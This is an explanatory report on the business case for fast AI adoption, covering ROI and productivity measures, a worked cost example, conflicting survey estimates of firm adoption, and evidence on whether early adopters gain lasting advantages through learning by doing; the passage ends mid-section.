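# Fast AI adoption by organisations: the arguments and the evidence on returns

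## What counts as a return on AI investment?

An organisation may give its staff an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot for drafting and searching, use a language model in customer service, or run AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. Spending on these tools has grown quickly. *The AI Value Levers* (Schatsky, 2026) cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that companies spent $37 billion in 2025 on generative AI, which produces new text, images or code. ChatGPT had appeared three years earlier.

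Managers disagree about how fast to buy AI. Many executives, consultants and AI companies argue that firms that delay lose market position, because early users learn sooner and take their customers. The Australian Government's guide for businesses, *Measure return on investment*, lists lost competitiveness and trouble attracting staff among the possible effects of delaying. Others argue that firms that hurry may pay a high price for something their supplier will soon sell cheaply. "Chances are [technology companies] are going to fix it in time," Johnson of the Agena Group told the Journal of Accountancy. Many finance chiefs seem to agree. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, and 42% of the firms that had not invested in AI gave the technology's immaturity as a reason. The argument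 is hard to settle partly because people mean different things by "adopting" AI and by its "return".

### Levels of adoption

A firm buys access when it pays for licences and lets staff log in. Regular use begins when staff use the tool in their ordinary work, and "AI adoption" usually means regular use in at least one part of an organisation. Deployment at scale means use across a whole process or organisation. Anything smaller is a pilot, a limited trial that the firm can abandon at small cost. Redesigned work goes further than deployment at scale, because the firm changes jobs or the order of steps in a process to suit what AI can do.

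Firms often reach one level but not the next. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Their companies had given just under 60% of workers access to approved AI tools, and fewer than 60% of those workers used them daily, so at most about a third of the workforce used them every day. Most of the companies (84%) had not redesigned jobs around AI.

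Surveys also change what they count as AI use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round of an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey. In 2017 a company counted as using AI only if it did so in a core part of the business or at scale. By 2025 regular use in a single business function was enough. Nearly nine in ten respondents met that definition in 2026, but only 44% said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise.

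The level of adoption matters for returns because costs and gains come at different times. Licence fees start on the first day, even if nobody uses the tool. A pilot can run for a few months with a small team and clean data, while full deployment needs integration with older systems, security reviews and maintenance. Deloitte describes projects that were planned for three months but took eighteen. A good ROI on a pilot is therefore weak evidence that the full system will have one.

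### The measures

Six measures come up again and again.

- Return on investment (ROI) is gains minus costs, divided by costs, over a stated period. A firm that spends $100 and gains $150 has an ROI of 50%.
- The payback period is the time a firm takes to recover its initial outlay. OpenStax's *Summary*, from a finance textbook, warns that payback ignores the time value of money: a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today.
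- Net present value (NPV) allows for that. The firm scales down future sums according to how far off they are, then subtracts the money going out from the money coming in. A positive result means the project is worth doing.
- EBIT, earnings before interest and taxes, is a common measure of operating profit. US securities regulators, in guidance that PwC reproduces, take "earnings" to mean net income under standard accounting rules. EBIT normally describes a whole company, so one AI project may barely move it.
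- Labour productivity is output, or sales, per worker or per hour worked.
- Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain.

Labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) are easy to confuse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains the difference with three imaginary firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so their TFP is equal. Carlos has the same number of workers and the same kind of excavator as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day, perhaps because he schedules better, so his TFP is higher.

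For real firms, Baslandze and colleagues start from what finance chiefs say AI did to sales and staffing:

growth in sales per worker = growth in sales − growth in employment

They then split the result:

growth in sales per worker = α × growth in capital per worker + growth in TFP

Here α is capital's share of income, set between 0.2 and 0.4 depending on the sector. Extra capital explained only about 15% of the gain, and the rest was counted as total factor productivity (TFP). This is partly because firms record AI subscriptions as running expenses, which keeps them out of the capital term. Neither formula subtracts the cost of those subscriptions, so a firm could raise its productivity on both measures while losing money on AI.

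### A worked example

Suppose a company buys each of its 1,000 staff a licence for an office AI assistant at $360 a year. It also spends a one-off $500 per person on training and on connecting the tool to its systems. Its first-year cost is $360,000 + $500,000 = $860,000.

Half the staff, 500 people, use the tool, and each saves 2 hours a week for 46 weeks, or 46,000 hours in total. At $60 an hour, that time is worth $2.76 million.

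If the firm stops there, it can announce a first-year ROI of 221%, but it has not yet received any money. The time saved becomes a financial gain only when the firm uses it to produce more or cut costs, and firms rarely manage that with every hour.

| Illustrative case | Gains | Costs | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one, all saved time counted | $2,760,000 | $860,000 | +221% |
| Year one, 50% realised | $1,380,000 | $860,000 | about +60% |
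| Year one, 25% realised | $690,000 | $860,000 | about −20% |
| Year two, 25% realised | $690,000 | $360,000 | about +92% |
| Both years together, 25% realised | $1,380,000 | $1,220,000 | about +13% |

The assumptions about use are plausible, at least for office assistants of the 2024 generation. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) reports that when the UK department gave out 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, about 64% of licence holders used it in a given week and about 30% on a given working day. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) describes a trial at another department in which staff reported saving 19 minutes a day, and Microsoft gives a figure of 26 minutes for a cross-government trial. Over a five-day week, those savings come to roughly 1.6 and 2.2 hours.

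### What decides the figure

The return depends heavily on the period measured. At the 25% rate, the firm loses money in year one and nearly doubles its money in year two, with the same tool and the same staff. It clears $330,000 a year after licence fees, so it recovers the one-off $500,000 in about eighteen months. At a 10% discount rate, with the one-off cost paid at the start and gains counted at each year's end, the NPV is about $73,000 over two years and $321,000 over three. These later gains assume that the tool lasts. If the firm switches to a better system after twelve months and has to train and integrate again at the same price, year two also returns −20%. AI changes fast enough to make this a real possibility, which is one reason advocates of speed and advocates of patience can disagree about the same licence.

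The Australian Government lists the visible costs of AI, such as licences, infrastructure and outside support, and the ones firms tend to overlook: staff time for training, testing, data preparation, governance and continuing oversight. In the example, $500 per person covers little more than one eight-hour day of staff time at $60 an hour. A second day of training would add $480,000 and lower the first-year ROI at the 25% rate to about −49%. If the firm had bought licences and training only for the 500 people who used the tool, its costs would have halved and the ROI would have been +60% instead of −20%.

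A flat licence fee is simple to count, but suppliers bill much AI use by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, so the bill grows with use. Token prices have fallen, but Tinkoff and colleagues report that consumption has grown faster, and about one in five of their respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Outsiders seldom see the full cost. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments at an online retailer in which AI features raised sales, but the researchers could not calculate an ROI because they did not observe the full costs of engineering, computing and organisation. They took the retailer's decision to expand its use of AI as a sign that the returns exceeded the costs, which is reasonable but not conclusive, because firms also expand projects that lose money.

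The share of the saving that the firm realises affects the answer in the example more than anything else. Schatsky points out that using less labour per unit of output is different from spending less on labour. If the firm cuts staff, its costs fall. If it keeps them and gives them other work, it gets more output from the same wage bill. If the freed time isn't used for more work, the firm gets neither benefit. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of people who use AI at work, found practically no correlation (0.008) between time saved and change in output.

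Nobody knows the realised share in advance, but an organisation can work out how high it must be for the investment to be worthwhile. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, calls such a threshold a switching value, meaning the value of an assumption at which a project stops being worth the money. In the example it is 31% in year one and 13% in year two. Under the manual, officials should also raise their cost estimates and cut their benefit estimates, because past appraisals have tended to be too optimistic.

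Estimates of hours saved need the same scrutiny. Staff in the Copilot trial at the Department for Business and Trade estimated that the tool saved them 2 hours on an average data-analysis task. The saving fell to 0.6 hours when the department's analysts counted as time lost any task whose output went unused or that staff did only because they had the tool.

### Compared with what?

The measured return on AI depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose the firm records $1.38 million more output than the year before. Compared with the previous year, its ROI is +60%. But if rising demand would have produced half of that increase without AI, the gain from AI is $690,000 and the ROI is −20%. Comparing with the previous year can also understate the return. If AI kept sales flat in a bad year when they would otherwise have fallen, the firm would record no gain.

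The right comparison for judging an AI investment is the same firm without AI. The UK government requires its officials to keep a "business as usual" option throughout an appraisal as the benchmark for the other options. Nobody can observe the firm without AI, so a manager has to estimate how it would have done, ideally by giving the tool to some teams at random and comparing them with the rest. The Department for Business and Trade assigned around 30% of its licences at random, but its published evaluation did not estimate what would have happened without them. The benchmark can also change over time, because a firm without AI may be worse off than it was last year if its competitors adopt AI.

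Many published returns skip this step or rely on someone's guess about it. An executive who answers a survey question about gains "due to AI" has to imagine the firm without AI. Stefano Puntoni, who co-wrote a survey in which most firms reported a positive ROI, told Schatsky that the answers are best seen as reflecting the "vibe". Some vendors' figures come from a hypothetical firm. Redmond Channel Partner (2024) describes a study of Copilot that the research company Forrester carried out for Microsoft, which makes Copilot. Forrester used survey responses to construct a business with 200 employees and $35 million in revenue, then credited it with 6% more revenue. Such a model can help a buyer list possible gains, but it is poor evidence that any particular firm obtained them.

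### Gains that are hard to count

Some benefits, most commonly better quality, do not fit into this calculation. If an analyst writes a better report for the same client at the same fee, revenue does not change. A firm can estimate the value of part of the improvement by comparing error rates and the cost of rework before and after, as the Australian Government suggests, but the rest raises revenue only if customers later stay longer or pay more.

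This may explain a gap that Baslandze and colleagues found. On average, finance chiefs estimated that AI added 1.8% to labour productivity in 2025, but their own answers about sales and staffing implied only 0.6%. The researchers think the difference probably reflects better quality and revenue that has not arrived yet. They note that the gains executives reported for 2025 roughly match the gains implied by their forecasts for 2026. This gives the explanation some support, but the same executives made the forecasts and may have overrated AI in both years.

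AI's contribution to new products is also hard to measure, because their sales depend on design, marketing and luck too, and there is no earlier version to compare them with. But leaving them out would be a serious omission. In the same survey, the firms with the largest implied gains tended to be those that had invested to improve their products or reach customers, more than those that wanted to cut costs.

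Learning is even harder to measure. A firm that uses AI for a year finds out which tasks suit it and how to check its output, and it cannot simply buy that knowledge later. The cost appears in this year's accounts, but the benefit comes in a future project, or goes to a competitor if the trained staff leave. Even a failed pilot may be worth its cost if it stops the firm from making a larger mistake. Harms also belong in the calculation, even when they have not been priced. In the Copilot trial at the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of respondents said they had come across false or misleading information that the tool presented as fact, and nobody estimated the cost of the errors that went unnoticed.

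The UK government advises officials to describe such effects alongside the financial total and weigh them openly. The firm in the example could do the same. At the 25% rate, it ends its first year $170,000 short, and its managers can ask whether better work and what the staff have learned are worth $170 per employee.

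## How many organisations use AI, and how deeply?

Published estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely, although researchers collected them all within about eight months. The lowest is 18%, which Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* using the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), reports 69% across four rich countries. The highest is 89%, from McKinsey's latest survey, by Tinkoff and colleagues.

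| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Weight of large firms | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues, Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | About 117,000 US businesses | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | Same as any other firm | 18% |
| Same answers, weighted by employment | Same | Same | In proportion to their staff | 32% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Current use of any technology on a list | In the US, in proportion to their staff | 69% |
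| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels of seniority | Regular use in at least one business function | 36% of respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | 89% |

### Why the estimates differ

About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of workers. Adoption rates therefore depend on whether firms are weighted equally or by number of employees. If nine firms have 10 employees each, one has 910, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms have adopted it but 91% of employees work for an adopter. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how many of the 910 employees have ever opened the tool.

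Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census figure with the 78% figure from the American part of the executive survey. Allen thinks the mix of firms is probably the main reason for the gap. Firms with fewer than 50 employees supplied about 90% of the Census responses but only 38% of those in the executive survey.

But that explanation looks incomplete. The 78% is weighted by employment, and the Census figure weighted the same way is 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%, and something else must explain the other 46.

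One possible explanation for the gap is that the surveys ask different questions. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list that included text generation, visual content creation, machine learning for data or images, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as using AI if it ticked any item. The list probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. Only 41% of firms across the four countries ticked text generation with large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Census respondents get a yes-or-no question with a few examples in brackets. Allen suggests that Census respondents may also have more substantial uses in mind, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

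The wording of a survey question can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out firms that used AI only for tasks such as drafting marketing copy. The think tank EIG reports a rate of 10% in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. Few of the extra firms can have started using AI in those two months, so the new wording probably explains most of the increase.

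Respondents' lack of knowledge explains less of the gap between the surveys. About 10% to 11% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI, but even if all of those firms did, the rate would stay below 30%. Non-response could matter more, because only about one business in ten answered the Census questions on AI, and the rest may use it more or less than those that answered. The American and British researchers who ran the executive survey recruited its members by telephone, confirmed their jobs and paid them nothing. This keeps out impostors, but executives who agree to answer a central bank's questions every month may not be typical either.

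McKinsey's 89% is the hardest figure to reconcile with the rest. Its question asks about "regular use", which is if anything a higher bar than the Census Bureau's one use in two weeks. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that McKinsey's respondents come from 97 countries, that McKinsey weights them by each country's share of world output, and that the result is not a count of firms. The sample includes many large employers, but size alone cannot explain the 89%, because the Census rate was only 50% to 60% among very large US firms in information, professional services and finance. Timing may explain some of the difference, and much of the rest probably comes from who chooses to answer a consultancy's questions about AI.

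The Census survey is the best source for the share of businesses that use AI, as Allen also concludes. The share of people whose employer uses it is probably well inside the range from 32% to 78%. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports a Gallup poll in which 47% of US employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier. A fifth were unsure.

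The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The figure is based on payment records and covers only customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Any payment during the month counts, so the figure includes firms that no longer use their subscriptions and misses firms that make heavy use of free chatbots but don't pay for AI.

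### The latest Census reading

By early December 2026 the Census rate had reached 25.0%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, an article on Goldman Sachs's tracker of AI adoption. This figure is slightly harder to compare with earlier ones because the question had changed again. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that on 19 October, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The last reading before the switch was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, so the new name does not seem to have confused many respondents.

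Willison's averages of six successive surveys, which run to early October 2026, show how use varies with size:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms are slightly more likely to use AI than those just above them in size. Allen notes that younger firms tend to be both active users and small, which may be part of the reason. A large firm has more chances to count as an adopter, because a company of 5,000 can answer yes if one team uses a chatbot.

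Sector matters at least as much. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use in early May at 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. On the latest reading, more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. A national figure such as "a quarter of firms" is therefore a poor guide to how many of a retailer's or a software publisher's competitors use AI.

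### How deeply adopters use it

The Census Bureau's extra questions in the winter of 2025–26 covered 15 business functions, such as finance, customer service and research. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* lists the most common as sales and marketing (52% of these firms), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Distribution, production and sourcing came last, so firms were using AI mostly for office work rather than in factories or warehouses.

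Firms also used AI for a narrow range of tasks. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help and 47% for analysing documents. Most firms (65%) kept to three tasks or fewer, and two-thirds said that AI only helped staff with existing tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

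McKinsey's respondents again reported more advanced use, with 56% saying their organisations used AI in three or more functions, up from 51% a year before. The gap between large and smaller organisations also widened in the use of AI agents. The share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% among organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, and stayed at 22% among the rest.

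Workers sometimes use AI before their firm adopts it. In the Census data, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Some firms have also adopted AI without their workers using it for their tasks.

How often people use AI gives a better sense of depth than whether they have tried it. Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. The other 47% used it less often or not at all. The daily share had doubled from 8% in mid-2025.

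Senior managers made little use of AI when Yotzov and colleagues surveyed them in the winter of 2025–26. In a typical working week, 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. From these bands, the researchers estimated an average of 1.5 hours a week. The UK average had risen from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year, so it is probably higher by now. Managers' personal use is an imperfect guide to their company's use, since a bank can use AI to detect fraud even if its finance chief never uses a chatbot. But it does suggest that many of the people who set AI budgets and answer surveys about its effects had little experience of using it.

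### What ChatGPT's records show

Surveys depend on memory and on what people are willing to admit. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using account records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two, both business school academics, were its paid contractors for the study. OpenAI has an interest in evidence that its customers are using the product more.

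The number of tokens ChatGPT produced for these customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output for firms that had adopted by June 2025 grew about fourfold. If the June 2025 total is 1, existing customers added about 3 and new customers another 3, so each group supplied about half of the growth.

This is good evidence that use deepens after a firm signs up. It is weaker evidence that firms get better at using AI, because use sped up in early 2026 among all customers, whenever they had joined. The paper takes this as a sign that something affected customers in general, beyond the usual growth after adoption. Token counts also measure the quantity of text, not its value, so a longer answer to the same question raises the count.

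In these records, early-career workers and trainees used the tool most. Six months after adoption, they sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer than average.

### Who adopts first

Chatterji and colleagues matched these accounts to the finances of US public companies. The median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median company without an account. Median market value was $5.0 billion among adopters and $316 million among the others. Median spending on research and development was $113 million among adopters and $10 million among the others.

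Besides size, adoption was linked to what companies had invested by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Companies that had spent more per employee on selling, general and administrative costs, a rough proxy for investment in management, training and organisation, were more likely to adopt, as were those that had spent more on research. The link with organisational spending halved and lost statistical significance when technology and other research-heavy sectors were excluded, so it may partly reflect which industries took up ChatGPT early. The comparison group includes firms that use a rival's AI, which probably makes the differences look smaller than they are.

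Yotzov and colleagues found much the same among British firms of all kinds. Those that used AI were larger and more productive, paid better, and had younger directors. Adopters were often strong businesses already, so their later results are a poor test of what AI did for them. Among the public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, the larger ones used it less per employee, so large companies do not necessarily use AI more intensively.

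### Forecasts and what followed

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, written for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared these forecasts with firms' actual use. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected rate. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14% (TechInformed, 2026). In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were (TechInformed, 2026).

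Highfill and Samuels read this as consistent with firms learning to judge where AI is useful to them, though they want a longer series before calling it a trend. The match is between national totals, so it could hold even if some firms planned to adopt AI and failed while others adopted it without planning to. Finance and professional services firms, already among the heaviest users, still underestimated how much their use would grow.

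In December, the latest reading, adoption again differed from firms' forecasts. It was 2.3 points above what they had predicted six months earlier, and 28.2% of firms now expect to use AI within the next six months. Executives' longer-term forecasts may be just as cautious. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and 75% expected to within three years, a rise of six points. In the UK, the share had risen by ten points in about the previous nine months.

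## Why might early adopters pull ahead?

Many early adopters were strong firms before they bought any AI, and some would lead their industries without it. Advocates of fast adoption claim that starting early is itself an advantage, and one that latecomers will struggle to overcome.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which companies pay for advice on AI, made this case in 2025. It classed 5% of firms as "future-built", 35% as scaling AI and beginning to gain from it, and 60% as getting hardly any material value despite heavy spending. It said the top 5% had moved early and reinvested their gains in AI. These firms planned to spend 26% more on IT than other firms and to devote up to 64% more of that budget to AI, and they expected twice the laggards' revenue gains by 2028. BCG concluded that everyone else needed to "move now". But it also described the leaders' methods as "available to all", and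 if that is true, it is hard to see why others could not catch up.

In September 2026, BCG's *AI Is Starting to Pay Off* (2026) reported that almost half of companies were generating value with AI, compared with a small elite a year before, so some of the companies that had been behind were apparently catching up. Two months earlier, BCG had published *The Second Mover Advantage* (Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner, 2026), subtitled "Why Now is the Time to Invest in AI". BCG has therefore told companies to invest now both because the leaders were pulling ahead and because there is an advantage in going second.

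OpenAI, which also has a stake in the answer, makes a similar claim from its own records. *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, published in May 2026, reports that firms at the 95th percentile of use generated 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, up from twice as many a year earlier. OpenAI described the heaviest users' advantage as "beginning to compound". OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that by June the top 10% of customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as the middle 10%, up from 2.6 times in January.

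These figures are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI re-ranks its customers every month, so the top 10% in June may not be the same firms as in January, and the gap between ranks can grow while firms change places. Agents also use far more computing than chats do, and by June OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced 64% of the tokens enterprise customers generated in Codex and ChatGPT combined. Much of the widening probably comes from some firms moving to agents before others. OpenAI cautions against treating the gap as a fixed divide.

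All these customers have the same models, though, so the differences must come from how firms use them. The case for speed depends on whether starting early makes firms better at using the models, and whether late starters can make the same improvement faster or more cheaply.

### Learning by doing

Firms learn from using a technology, for example which tasks suit AI, and economists call this learning by doing. Some chief executives pushed for wide use of AI in 2025 partly to encourage such learning. In April Tobi Lütke of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff that regular use of AI was now a basic expectation of the job, and that teams wanting more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work. He argued that people learn to use AI well by using it a lot. In June Andy Jassy of Amazon, which sells AI services, urged employees to experiment with AI whenever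 they could.

A learning curve shows how much a head start of this kind is worth. Suppose the cost of doing one unit of work with AI falls by 20% each time a firm doubles its cumulative use. If N is cumulative use, counted in years at a constant volume, and the cost after one year is 100, then:

unit cost = 100 × N^−0.32

The exponent is −0.32 because 2^−0.32 is about 0.8. Suppose firm A starts two years before firm B, and both put the same amount of work through AI every year.

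| End of A's year | A's years of use | B's years of use | A's unit cost | B's unit cost | A's cost below B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 60 | 70 | 15% |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 51 | 7% |

Both firms keep learning, but each doubling of experience takes longer than the one before. A doubles its experience in its second year, while doubling the experience it has after five years takes another five. B stays two years behind A, and that gap matters less over time.

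A keeps its lead if learning also raises its use. If lower costs let A do twice as much work with AI each year as B, A's costs are still about a quarter lower after ten years, and the gap never falls below 20%. A also keeps its lead if use grows quickly at the same rate in both firms. If use doubles every year at both, A always has at least four times B's cumulative use, and its costs settle about 36% below B's. This second case may be closer to present conditions, given how fast use has grown among ChatGPT Enterprise's existing customers. Such growth cannot continue indefinitely, and the gap starts to close when it slows.

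Copying would reduce A's advantage. If B can pick up half of A's two-year head start from suppliers, consultants and A's former employees, A's advantage after its third year is 12% instead of 30%. The 20% learning rate is also only an assumption. Aircraft makers in the 1930s cut labour at about that rate, but the rate for office work with AI could be different.

### Whether experienced users do better

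Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most direct evidence that people improve with use. In its Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Conversations with the longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Because those users might have brought easier tasks, the researchers also compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after they also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

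The longer-standing users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude on a piece of work and less likely to hand over the whole task in one instruction. They used it more for work and for a wider range of tasks.

That is consistent with learning by doing, but it doesn't establish it. The comparison is between different people in the same week, not one group followed as it gained experience. Early users of Claude may have been more technical from the start. People who got poor results and gave up are missing from the data, which makes the remaining experienced users look better. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters and drop-outs could skew the comparison, and says that over time it will be able to separate these effects from learning. Even taken at face value, a gap of 3 to 5 points after six months or more is modest.

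Skill at using AI seems to vary a lot between people. In an experiment by Anand and Idan (2026), *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, participants taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials, assigned at random. The model raised performance on average, but the gains went mostly to people who were good at drawing out, filtering and checking its answers. Participants who were poor at this gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit.

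This supports the premise that skill with AI is worth having. But Anand and Idan also gave some participants conceptual maps, simple aids that show how the ideas in a subject connect, and the spread in results narrowed. If a firm can write down and teach part of the skill, a latecomer can too, and may need much less than two years.

### When a new model arrives

An early adopter's skills may also go out of date. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI 2025 report* (2025) says the company releases a new feature roughly every three days. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor and one of the best-known advocates of experimenting widely with AI, described in an interview for Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick* how quickly AI went from being a "toy" to something that forced people to change how they did all their coding. Some of what a team learned by perfecting its chatbot prompts in 2024 was of little use for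 supervising agents in 2026.

Suppose the learning curve also assumes that half of what each firm has learned becomes useless every year. After A's third year, its cost advantage is then about 16% instead of 30%, and by the tenth year it has practically disappeared.

It is uncertain how much of what early users learn goes out of date. The longer-standing users in Anthropic's data had all signed up before the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. About half of paid conversations in the February sample used Opus models, so some of what these users knew probably carried over to newer systems, unless they were better users all along.

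Advocates of speed also reply that the more valuable knowledge is about the firm's own work, and that this knowledge lasts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never written code but knew exactly which reconciliation rules a program had to enforce would count as an expert.

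Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that Claude judged the session successful and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. The researchers compared sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and everyone else 5% to 7% of the time. Working in software mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

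Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. The finding is still plausible, and most of the gain came from moving from novice to intermediate, a level which a person with a working knowledge of the job would reach.

An organisation's knowledge of its own processes supports the case for fast adoption less than it first appears. An insurer that has handled claims for forty years knows its claims process whether or not it uses AI, and that expertise will make AI more useful whether it adopts early or late. The insurer does have to use AI to learn which steps AI handles well, where it makes mistakes and who should check them. But a better model is more likely to change these lessons than the insurer's knowledge of its claims process.

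### Related knowledge

Another argument is that early adopters are better able to learn. In 1990 the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm needs related knowledge to recognise the value of new knowledge, take it in and use it. They called this ability absorptive capacity. A firm with nobody who understands data may be unable to tell a good AI system from a bad one. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fall so far behind that it no longer notices the opportunities it is missing. On this view, a firm that delays adopting AI becomes less able to judge when to adopt it.

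Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tested a version of this idea by using US job advertisements to examine whether firms that took up remote work during the pandemic were quicker to take up generative AI. Firms that are good with technology may do both, so Schubert used differences in how strongly local labour markets pushed firms towards remote work. For example, two firms may be in the same industry, with similar technical hiring and similar jobs that staff could do from home, but one recruits in cities where many other employers can offer home working. That firm has to offer more home working to compete for staff. If it later advertises more jobs involving generative AI than the other, remote work is a likely cause.

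Schubert estimates that a 10-percentage-point higher remote share of hiring in 2021–22 raised the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI by about 0.4 points two years later. Comparing occupations within the same firm gives an effect of about 0.7 points. These effects are large, because only about 0.1% of the average firm's advertisements mentioned generative AI.

Remote work also led firms to hire for more technical and managerial skills, and firms with those skills more readily adopted AI where they had potential uses for it. On earnings calls, executives linked remote work to spending on data systems, cloud computing and security, and then named the same kinds of investment when they discussed generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues similarly found that public companies with more software on their books per employee in 2021 were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, though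 this link was also uncertain outside research-heavy sectors.

One of Schubert's results fits this account less well. The effect was considerably larger at firms that required staff to come to the office, which he takes as a sign that remote work had not suited them. Those firms may have turned to AI to fix a problem, whether or not remote work had made them better at adopting it. Job advertisements show what a firm says it wants from new staff, but they are weak evidence of how much it uses AI or whether it benefits.

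Schubert's evidence supports preparing early more than it supports buying AI early. Remote work made firms readier for generative AI, and much of what it left behind was ordinary, such as better data systems, cloud software and people who could manage change. A cautious firm could keep up its absorptive capacity by investing in these and running a few pilots, without deploying AI at scale.

### Redesigned work

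Redesigning work may be the hardest part of adoption to speed up. Accenture's *Impact to advantage* argues that few firms have AI across the whole enterprise because rethinking how work, data and technology fit together takes time. In its figures, 86% of organisations planned to raise their AI investment in 2026, but only 21% reported redesigning work from end to end. Accenture sells help with such projects, but Deloitte also found that most companies had not redesigned jobs around AI.

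The argument for speed is that spending more cannot make up for starting late. If a bank needs four years to rebuild its lending process and starts in 2026, it finishes in 2030. A rival that starts in 2028 finishes in 2032, even with a larger budget, so the first bank has the new process two years earlier.

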